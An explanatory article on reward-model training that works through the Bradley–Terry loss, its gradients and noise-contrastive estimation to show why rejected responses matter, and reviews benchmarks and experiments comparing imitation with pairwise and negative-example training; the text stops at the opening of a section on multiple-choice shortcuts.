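# Why reward models need rejected responses

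## What a reward model is and how it learns from pairs of answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score, which should track the response's quality. The prompt is the text a person gives an AI system, such as a question or an instruction, and the response is the text the system produces. Developers build reward models because many of the qualities they look for, such as helpfulness or tact, have no formula. They can use an exact checker instead when one exists, as it does for the final answer to a mathematics problem or for code with unit tests. Practitioners use learned rewards for proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers, which have no exact checker, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026).

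The model whose responses the reward model scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by receiving rewards for what it does. One use of a reward model is to train the policy, in a loop that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage.

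The other main use leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Both uses favor responses with high scores. If a bad response scores well by mistake, best-of-N sampling selects it and training makes the policy produce more like it, so the mistake does more harm than an ordinary scoring error.

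Some developers don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself on pairs of better and worse responses, so the worse responses change what the policy writes rather than how a reward model scores answers.

### One pair, two scores, one loss

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. One response checks the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. Another states that 80° is more than 90° and concludes that the triangle is obtuse. This question comes from a test set, but a training pair has the same parts: a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. The better response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. *Reward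 Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

A reward model normally starts as a pretrained language model. Its builders replace the part that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number, the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters. The model scores the prompt with the chosen response and, separately, the prompt with the rejected response. The two scores are compared only afterwards, in the training loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce.

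To turn two scores into a prediction about the label, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It also serves to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Here it reads:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / (exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻)))

In this formula x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The function r is the reward model, so r(x, y⁺) is the score of the chosen response. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and exp is the exponential function, which makes every score positive. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator would prefer y⁺, if the scores were right. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, y⁺)) gives a shorter form:

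P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The symbol σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood estimation, in which training searches for the parameters that make the labels in the dataset most probable. The procedure is a form of logistic regression on score differences.

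Suppose that early in training the correct triangle answer scores 0.2 and the wrong one 1.2. The margin, which is the chosen score minus the rejected score, is −1. The formula gives the correct answer a 27% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 1.31. If the scores later become 1.9 and −0.1, the margin is 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Equal scores would give a probability of 50%.

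The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 10 produce the same loss as scores of 2 and 0, so no particular score marks a response as acceptable. Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so adding five points to every response to one prompt would not change the loss on any training pair. This is why, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* puts it, Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only within one prompt. For example, a poem that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a proof that scores 1 on another.

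Malik and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset of 270,000 such pairs, with the language model GPT-4o supplying the preferences. Annotators may also rank several responses at once. According to Lambert, OpenAI collected four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Where annotators record how much better a response is, most developers keep only which response was preferred. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term that required a larger score gap for stronger preferences, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

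Reward models are commonly trained on pairs of responses, but pairs are not required. An outcome reward model, used mostly for reasoning tasks, learns from responses individually labeled correct or incorrect and predicts the probability that a response is correct. Training it does not require two responses to the same prompt, but the data still include incorrect responses.

### Judges that write a verdict

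The kind of reward model just described is called a scalar reward model because it outputs a single number. It is one kind of judge, meaning any model used to evaluate responses. Another kind, the generative judge, is a language model that writes out its evaluation. It typically receives judging instructions, the prompt and two responses labelled A and B, and ends with a verdict for one of them. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of instructions, which lists criteria such as relevance and accuracy and includes directions to give a short explanation before the verdict and to ignore the order and length of the responses.

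Some generative judges output only the verdict and others write out their reasoning beforehand. An existing language model can do the job with no further training, but developers also train models specifically for it. The simplest method uses the same labelled pairs as before and raises the probability of the correct letter:

loss = −log π(correct letter | instructions, prompt, response A, response B)

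Here π is the probability that the judge assigns to a piece of text. Another method lets the judge reason freely and rewards it when its verdict matches the label, so the judge also trains on its own wrong verdicts. Both methods still use the rejected response, but as part of the input.

Generative judges are awkward to use for training a policy, because training requires a number for each response. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a common solution in *RRC*. The judge compares each response with a reference response from the same policy, and the reward is the probability the judge gives to a verdict in favour of the new response. This works less well when the judge reasons first, because the probability is often close to 0 or 1 by the time the judge reaches its verdict.

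### How researchers measure judging ability

The simplest measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the better response higher. *RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first public benchmark for reward models, and it counted a win whenever the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. Random guessing gets half of such pairs right, which leaves only the range from 50% to 100% to separate weak models from perfect ones.

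RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, pairs each chosen response with three rejected ones in most of its tasks. The model being tested must rank the chosen response first among the four, so the accuracy of random guessing falls to 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses |
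|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a stated constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach an incorrect answer |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the chosen response declines |
| Focus | 495 | They are off topic or answer a slightly different question |
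| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, while several other answers are equally correct |

The Ties domain has its own scoring. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should score above every incorrect answer, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. The final benchmark score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

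The best model in Malik and colleagues' results is Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 84.1 but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. *Skill-RM* (2026) compares the same 84.1 with 71.0 and 70.1 for two generative judges four times the size. These systems differ in their training data as well as their form, so the comparison doesn't show that scalar models judge better in general. When Wang and colleagues trained one model of each kind from the same language model on the same preference data, the generative one ranked responses considerably better on two other benchmarks. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used the two models to train a policy.

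Ranking accuracy is weak evidence of whether a judge would accept a bad response shown on its own. Researchers measure that with the false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that a judge accepts. The rate can be calculated directly for judges that answer "correct" or "incorrect", but a scalar reward model outputs a score, so someone must first choose a threshold for acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that one language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In a different test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The tests are not comparable, so the figures do not show which judge is better, but they do show that one judge can be much more prone to accepting wrong answers and another to rejecting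 right ones.

When a policy is rarely correct, even a modest false positive rate in the judge can mean that most accepted responses are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows how to calculate this. If α is the share of the policy's responses that are correct, ε is the false positive rate, and the judge accepts every correct response, then the share of accepted responses that are wrong is (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε). With ε at 10%, about 9% of accepted responses are wrong if the policy is right half the time, and about 91% are wrong if it is right once in a hundred attempts. Sampling more responses until one passes therefore helps least on the hardest problems, where most responses that pass are wrong.

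A third measure looks at the use itself and asks how much best-of-N sampling gains from the judge. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls the quantity recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best possible picks − quality of random picks)

Recovery ranges from 0% for a judge no better than chance to 100% for a perfect one. In a test with 5,000 prompts and four responses to each, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge each response on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which many practitioners would consider respectable, yet recovery was only 21%. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, because every model responded poorly to some prompts and the judge scored all of those responses low. Within a single prompt, the correlation was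 0.27, and the judge gave identical scores to about two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the same judge which one was better raised recovery from 21% to 61%.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a fair guide to how well it picks the best of several responses, known as best-of-N performance. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

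Accuracy is a much weaker guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. The same researchers trained policies with 17 reward models. Nine came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. They scored between about 50 and 69 on the benchmark, yet produced policies of nearly equal quality. Three others from a different family scored higher, between 69 and 73, but barely improved the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found something similar for generative judges of creative writing. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that gave only a verdict trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The experiment shows that a judge can do well on a fixed set of pairs and less well on the responses that a changing policy produces. It doesn't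 establish that reasoning caused the difference, because the two groups of judges had also learned by different methods and another language model rated the resulting stories.

Training a reward model this way depends on a supply of bad answers, and it is not obvious why it should when its builders want good ones. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first stage in training a policy, requires only good responses for the model to imitate. A reward model could, in principle, learn in a similar way from a large collection of excellent answers and score a new response by how closely it resembles them.

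## What the rejected answer does in the training loss

Reward models need rejected responses partly because, without the rejected response's score, the Bradley–Terry loss would no longer favour a model that can tell good responses from bad ones.

### How one pair changes the model

Training changes the reward model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its scores, in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient sets the direction and size of each step, because it measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Write m for the margin, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), so that the loss for a pair is −log σ(m). The derivative of this loss with respect to m is σ(m) − 1, which equals −σ(−m). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is

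∇loss = −σ(−m) × [∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal weight. If a parameter affects both scores by the same amount, the two pushes cancel and the parameter doesn't change. For example, the two answers to the triangle question share a topic, a tone and most of their vocabulary, so the update comes mainly from the difference between a correct check of the 80° angle and an incorrect one.

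The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order, since σ(m) is the probability it assigns to the labelled order. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the loss is about 0.37 and the weight is about 0.31. At a margin of 5 the weight is only about 0.007, so it would take about 46 such pairs to change the model as much as one pair with a margin of 0.8, other things being equal.

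| Margin | Loss | Weight (probability of the wrong order) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

An easily rejected answer, such as a garbled one, therefore contributes something early in training and almost nothing once the model has learned to score it low. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but not subtle truthfulness. A drawback of the weighting is that a mislabelled pair also receives a large weight when the model ranks it correctly, because the ranking contradicts the label.

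The size of a step depends on both the weight σ(−m) and the bracket in the gradient. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bracket depends on how differently the model represents the two responses. The model's final linear layer computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the final internal state (a list of numbers), w is a list of weights, w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a constant. For w, the length of the gradient is exactly σ(−m) times the distance between the two internal states. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form, assuming that the network behaves smoothly. If two pairs have the same margin but the states in one are ten times as far apart, that pair would change w ten times as much.

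When the rejected answer is a near miss, the pair produces a weak update even if the model ranks it wrongly, because the two answers have almost the same internal state. A correct program and a copy with one logical error are an example. In the original RewardBench, reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances between internal states and the smallest average gradients of the four categories. Xie and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average. This improved accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some settings. They tested it on two fairly small models, with about 2 and 3 billion parameters.

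### Training without the rejected response

Without the rejected score, the loss becomes −log σ(r(x, y⁺)), which falls whenever the score of a chosen response rises. A model that gives every response a score of 5 has a loss of 0.007 on every example, and raising that constant score to 10 lowers the loss to 0.00005. As the constant grows, the loss approaches zero, which is the lower limit even for a model that ranks responses accurately.

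A reward model trained without rejected responses can lower its loss while ignoring both the prompt and the response. Training only has to shrink the weights w to zero and keep raising the constant b. This doesn't work with the ordinary loss, which subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, so b cancels. Without rejected responses, the model might still score some responses above others, since it starts from a language model that already represents text in a structured way. But the loss does not favor a useful ordering over a useless one.

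Maximum likelihood estimation can fail in the same way. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, consider models that assign each data point a positive number but do not require those numbers to add up to one, as probabilities must. If the overall scale of these numbers is a free parameter, maximum likelihood estimation breaks down because raising the scale increases the likelihood without limit.

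Supervised fine-tuning works with good responses alone because a language model's probabilities for the next word always sum to one. Raising the probability of the word in a good response lowers the others, so the words that were not used serve as built-in alternatives. Reward scores have no fixed total, so training needs something besides the chosen responses to keep them from rising.

Pairs are not essential for this. Suppose annotators rate individual responses from 1 to 5, and the model learns by regression, which means that training minimises the squared difference between score and rating:

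loss = (r(x, y) − rating)²

If every example has the top rating, a model that always outputs 5 fits the data perfectly. This is the same failure as before, except that the constant score stops at 5 instead of growing. If four responses have ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1, the best constant output is 3, and its average loss is 2.5. A model that tells the responses apart can reduce the loss to zero, so training favours learning the difference. Labels of "correct" and "incorrect" work the same way, and fail the same way if every label is "correct".

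A model can even learn to predict comparisons from ratings that vary. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that if the errors in individual scores are small, the pairwise probabilities must be accurate. The argument uses the fact that the sigmoid, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability, has a slope of at most 1/4. If each score is within 0.2 of its true value, their difference is off by at most 0.4, and the predicted probability by at most 0.1.

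A reward model therefore needs responses that vary in quality. Pairs are one way to supply them, and they have an advantage over separate ratings. If a rating dataset has one response per prompt, a model can lower its loss by learning which prompts tend to get poor responses, without learning to judge the responses. Comparing two responses to the same prompt prevents this, because anything the model infers from the prompt alone adds equally to both scores.

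### Why the scores have no fixed zero

The same cancellation is why Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only within one prompt. Zhao shows that any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt drops out of the margin when it is part of both scores. Each prompt can therefore have its own offset, and more data can't determine that offset if every comparison stays within one prompt.

The offset doesn't affect the choice between responses to one prompt, but it matters when someone sets a single acceptance threshold for all prompts. A right and a wrong answer to an easy question might score 9 and 7, while a right and a wrong proof of a hard theorem score −1 and −3. Both pairs have a margin of 2 and so the same loss, but a threshold of 0 would accept both answers to the easy question and reject both proofs.

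Some developers add a penalty to keep the scores from drifting. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on web text, with the true continuation of a passage as the chosen response and continuations of other passages as rejected ones. They added the squares of all scores, times a small coefficient, to the loss. Scores of 9 and 7 have the same margin as scores of 1 and −1, but their squares sum to 130 instead of 2, so the penalty pulls the scores towards zero without requiring a smaller margin. This sets a common level by convention but does not measure absolute quality, because two excellent answers and two poor ones can both end up centred on zero.

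The penalty also helped best-of-N sampling. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the gain in peak accuracy over an untrained reward model from 2.8 points to more than 5. The offsets cannot explain this, since best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt. Fan and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits extreme scores, and best-of-N is particularly likely to pick responses whose scores are mistakenly high.

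### The ideal score as a ratio

The rejected response stops the scores from rising together, and it also helps determine what they mean. The mathematics comes from *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010), which introduced a technique of the same name for fitting models whose probabilities are too hard to normalize for maximum likelihood to be practical. The technique mixes real data with artificial noise and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If there is as much noise as data, and an item is four times as common in the data as in the noise, the best possible classifier gives odds of 4 to 1 that the item is real. The logarithm of those odds is the log of the ratio between the item's density in the data and its density in the noise. Since the researchers chose the noise distribution, they know its densities and can use the ratio to work out the distribution of the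 data.

The method can only learn about regions that the noise covers. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the example that estimation is impossible when the data are all positive numbers and the noise is all negative numbers. They also recommend noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can tell data from very different noise without learning much about the data's structure.

*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) extended the theory to models that predict an output from an input, such as the next word from the preceding ones. In one variant, the model has to rank the true output above K noise outputs for the same input. With K = 1, the loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. Ma and Collins proved that this ranking variant recovers the right probabilities even if every input has its own unknown scale. The other variant,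 which classifies outputs as real or noise, needs either a scale that is the same for all inputs or a model flexible enough to learn each one. The unknown scale corresponds to a reward model's offset for each prompt.

In October 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, applied this reasoning to a reward model for image captions. Their chosen responses were captions from the web, and most of their rejected responses were edited copies of those captions, in which, for example, a red fence became a blue one. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the ideal score is

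s*(x, y) = (1/β) × log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + C

Here x is the prompt, including the image, and y is the response. p(y | x) is the probability of finding y among the chosen responses to x, and q(y | x) is the probability of finding it among the rejected ones. The positive number β multiplies the margin in Li and colleagues' loss and equals 1 in the usual version. The constant C is the same for all prompts because they also compare each chosen caption with rejected captions for other images. If they compared responses only within a prompt, C would be a separate offset for each prompt.

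The proof considers two responses, a and b, to the same prompt. Suppose a makes up 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, while b makes up 20% of the chosen and 80% of the rejected. If training draws the chosen and rejected responses independently, a is chosen over b in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the draws, and b is chosen over a in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The remaining draws compare a response with itself and have no effect. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted odds match the observed odds of 16 to 1, which requires a to score log 16 ≈ 2.77 higher than b. The log ratio formula gives this difference, since a scores log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and b scores about −1.39. The log ratio matches the odds for every pair of responses at once, so it minimises the whole loss.

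The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model can give any score to any response, and the training data are unlimited.
- Every response that can occur among the chosen ones can also occur among the rejected ones, and the reverse. Otherwise the ideal margin is infinite.
- Training draws the chosen and the rejected response independently of each other.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not fully meet these conditions. Some of their rejected captions describe a different image and would never appear as the chosen caption. One in eight of their training comparisons also pairs a caption with an edited copy of itself, which depends on the original. In the example above, that share of dependent pairs would lower the ideal margin from log 16 to log 11, or about 2.40.

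Independence fails more seriously when annotators pick the better of two responses, as in most preference data. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some underlying reward, the ideal margin between two responses is the difference in that reward, however often each is rejected. The density ratio therefore applies to datasets where a response's source determines whether it is labeled rejected. In data ranked by annotators, the available rejected responses still determine which distinctions the data cover, and a real model has to extrapolate to the rest.

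Where the ratio does apply, a property equally common among chosen and rejected responses has no effect on the score. Li and colleagues illustrate this with responses that have a topic and are either correct or incorrect. If 90% of the chosen responses are correct, whatever their topic, and the builder takes the rejected responses at random from other prompts, then 90% of the rejected responses are correct too. The two figures cancel in the ratio, so the ideal model rewards responses for being on topic but scores correct and incorrect ones equally. If the builder instead makes each rejected response by keeping the topic and switching correct to incorrect, or the reverse, the ideal margin in favour of the correct version is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the model learns to value correctness even though one label in ten is wrong.

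The ratio also has no term for how bad a response is. A response scores low because it resembles the rejected ones, so a serious error may not lower the score if the rejected responses never contain that kind of error. Li and colleagues concluded that rejected responses should come from the policy's own errors, and tested the idea.

### How rejected answers set the direction of a simple scorer

Real models cannot give any score to any response, so Li and colleagues also analysed the model they actually used. It is a linear scorer: the language model's internal state h stays fixed, and training adjusts only the weights w in the score w·h. They assume a penalty of (λ/2) × ‖w‖² on large weights, where λ sets its strength and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With d for the difference h⁺ − h⁻ between the chosen and the rejected state, the gradient of the loss and the penalty together is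 zero when

w = (β/λ) × average of [σ(−β w·d) × d]

The factor σ(−β w·d) is again the probability the model gives to the wrong order. The weights therefore point along an average of the chosen-minus-rejected differences, in which the pairs the scorer ranks worst count most. The weights also appear on the right-hand side, so the equation doesn't give them directly, but it has exactly one solution.

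A small example shows how much the learned weights depend on the rejected responses. Let h have two features, correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words. Every chosen answer is correct and 200 words long, so its features are (1, 2). Let β = 1 and λ = 0.12. The last two columns of the table show how the resulting weights score two new answers, a wrong one of 400 words and a correct one of 100 words.

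| Rejected answers | Difference d | Weights for correctness and length | Score of long wrong answer | Score of short correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 words | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong, 300 words | (1, −1) | 1, −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Half of each kind above | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1.5, 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Correct, 100 words | (0, 1) | 0, 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The chosen answers are identical in all four rows. When the rejected answers are short, the model rewards length and prefers the long wrong answer. When they are long, it penalises length and prefers the short correct one, but the same weights would give a correct answer of 400 words a lower score (−3) than a wrong answer of 100 words (−1). Each model ranks all of its own training pairs correctly, so accuracy on similar pairs would not reveal the problem. Mixing short and long wrong answers in equal numbers removes the effect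 of length. If the rejected answers are correct but short, the model learns nothing about correctness.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. They ranked their edited captions by how much the edit lowered the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. They then trained one linear scorer on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two scorers were almost equally accurate on one benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On another benchmark, one scorer was 6.4 points better at detecting descriptions of things not in the image but 6.6 points worse at reasoning.

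The equation holds exactly only for fixed features and a fixed penalty. Li and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the steps for each weight and can settle on a somewhat different solution. Training most reward models also updates the whole network, so the internal states change along with the scores. The network could then learn features that separate correctness from length more cleanly than the two in the example. But if length and correctness always go together in the training pairs, the loss does not favour either one.

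## Can a model learn to judge from good answers alone?

A reward model learns little from the Bradley–Terry loss without rejected responses. However, a language model can learn to imitate good answers, and the probability it then gives to a new response can serve as a score. This works to some extent, but judges also trained on bad answers did better in most direct comparisons. The difference was negligible on several tasks, and some of the largest gains came from tests whose wrong answers are recognisable by their style.

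A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a whole response, called its likelihood, is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. Each token adds a negative number to this sum, so long responses tend to score lower. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a response of 100 tokens has a log-likelihood of −69 and one of 200 tokens has −139. Many researchers therefore use the average per token, which is −0.69 for both.

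### Imitation and comparison on the same tasks

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared imitation with preference learning in language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For imitation, they trained a model to write the better response in each training pair, then ranked new responses by the average log-likelihood the model assigned them. For preference learning, they trained a model to score responses, using both responses in each pair and the Bradley–Terry loss.

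The tasks were either ranked, with responses better or worse by degree, or binary, with responses right or wrong.

| Task | What the model judges | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Which of two summaries people preferred | Ranked | Pairs far better |
| HellaSwag | Which ending of a short description makes most sense | Ranked | Pairs far better |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | Ranked | Pairs clearly better |
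| Code correctness | Whether a Python function passes its tests | Binary | About equal |
| Lambada | Whether a word correctly completes a passage | Binary | About equal |
| Four ethics tasks | Whether an action or statement is acceptable, fair or in character | Binary | About equal |

On the ranked tasks, the advantage of pairs also tended to grow with model size. Askell and colleagues find this intuitive, because imitation on ranked data has to use either the very best responses, which are few, or many mediocre ones, which are poor examples to copy. Two mediocre summaries are useful as a pair because a preference model can learn which is better even if neither is worth imitating. The summary dataset had 64,000 pairs for training.

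The code experiment is the most careful of the binary ones. Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories and kept only each function's name, inputs and description. Language models then wrote new versions, which the researchers ran against the original tests. Both the correct and the incorrect versions came from models, so the preference model could not succeed by telling human code from machine code. To compare the training methods, the researchers had a model write 100 versions of each function and measured how often the top-ranked version was correct. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect versions did very little better than imitation, which uses correct versions alone.

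One explanation for this result is that bad examples matter less when a model has already seen very many good ones. The code models had a strong baseline because they had already trained on a great deal of similar Python. An earlier experiment on mathematics problems favoured a trained verifier over imitation, but it used thousands of problems rather than millions of Python files.

The four binary ethics tasks are weaker evidence about the role of bad examples than they seem. The training text described a situation and ended with the correct label, such as "good" or "bad", which the imitation model learned to write. The model therefore also saw bad actions, labelled as bad. With only two labels, raising the probability of the right one lowers that of the wrong one, so both methods had almost the same information.

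Training on bad examples can also produce a judge that ranks answers worse than plain likelihood does. In a separate test, Askell and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human text from text by a language model with 13 billion parameters, and used it to rank answers to Lambada. The language model's own likelihood ranked them much better. As in noise-contrastive estimation, the classifier learns only how the two sources differ. It gives a token that is equally probable in both sources a score of 0.5, whether that probability is 90% or 0.01%, so the score leaves out what the language model already gets right. Multiplying the classifier's odds that a token is human-written by the token's probability under the language model restores that information, and the combined score could improve on likelihood alone.

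Imitation and pairwise training also worked better together in another experiment. Askell and colleagues first trained some models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, before the final training on a task. When this preliminary round used only the pairwise loss, it helped if the final dataset was small, but with more data it did worse than no preliminary round. Using only imitation of the better responses made little difference, while using the sum of the two losses helped consistently. The researchers hypothesize that a model trained on the pairwise loss alone learns trivial features, such as length and word frequency, and that imitation forces it to represent the language more fully.

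### Separate models of right and wrong answers

Askell and colleagues compared whole methods, so their results don't show how much each bad example contributes. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, designed a judge in which right and wrong answers can vary independently. They train two copies of the same language model, one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. Each copy, which they call a head, learns by ordinary imitation and never sees a right and a wrong answer side by side. The score of an answer y to a question x is the difference between its two log-likelihoods:

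score(x, y) = log p₊(y | x) − log p₋(y | x)

Here p₊ is the probability from the positive head and p₋ is the probability from the negative head. An ideal reward model learns this same log ratio when chosen and rejected responses come from separate sources, but here two models each estimate one part of it.

One of their test questions asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is table salt, and one of the wrong options is salt water. Suppose the positive head gives these answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, barely separating them. If the negative head gives them 0.10 and 0.40, the scores are log 3 ≈ 1.10 for table salt and log 0.7 ≈ −0.36 for salt water.

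The question comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Hamdan and Yuret trained on up to 6,615 questions and tested on 1,172 others. They also used HellaSwag, with 39,905 training and 10,042 test questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
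| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Right answers alone helped the first model on ARC-Challenge but otherwise changed little. Adding wrong answers raised accuracy by about 12 to 18 points in every row.

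Most of the gain came early. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers raised accuracy by nearly 15 points with only eight more training steps. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a model cannot learn much science from a few dozen wrong answers, so it must have already learned it in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. They think it learned from the wrong answers to separate what is true from what merely sounds plausible.

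Additional training on right answers was hardly necessary. When the untrained model replaced the positive head, so that all the additional training used wrong answers, accuracy followed a similar curve with the same sharp jump. Accuracy also rose as the negative head's weight in the score increased, and peaked at a weight of about 0.9 to 1.0.

Training the positive head on right answers made right answers more probable but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training the negative head on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more probable and right answers less probable, even though it saw no right answers during this training. Subtracting the negative head's log-likelihood therefore penalises mistakes that the positive head fails to rule out.

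Hamdan and Yuret trained the negative head on three sets of wrong answers to find out which kind works best. The first set paired each science question with one of its own wrong options, such as "salt water". The second used wrong options from other science questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements". The third used text from unrelated tests, such as "is playing the piano". Plausible wrong answers from the same question worked best, but even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 66.3% for right answers alone.

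That last figure suggests that the comparison is not entirely fair, because text about playing the piano contains no information about wrong answers in science. The method with wrong answers divides one likelihood by another, while the baseline with right answers uses a single likelihood. Division alone may help, because it cancels the advantage of answers with common wording, which are probable after almost any question. A fairer baseline would divide the positive head's likelihood by the untrained model's, but Hamdan and Yuret do not report one. About 4 of the 15 points could therefore come from the scoring method, while the other 11 or so required wrong answers related to science.

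The sharp jump has a similar complication, because part of it may come from a lower starting point. Before training, the two heads are identical, so their ratio is the same for every answer and contains no information, whereas the untrained model's likelihood already picks the right answer 60% of the time. A score based on the ratio therefore has more room to improve in the first few steps.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

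The negative head could also have learned to recognize how people or machines phrase wrong options. That phrasing would be a shortcut, a surface feature that separates good from bad responses in a dataset but doesn't make them good or bad. A judge that relies on a shortcut can do well on the test and fail on ordinary responses.

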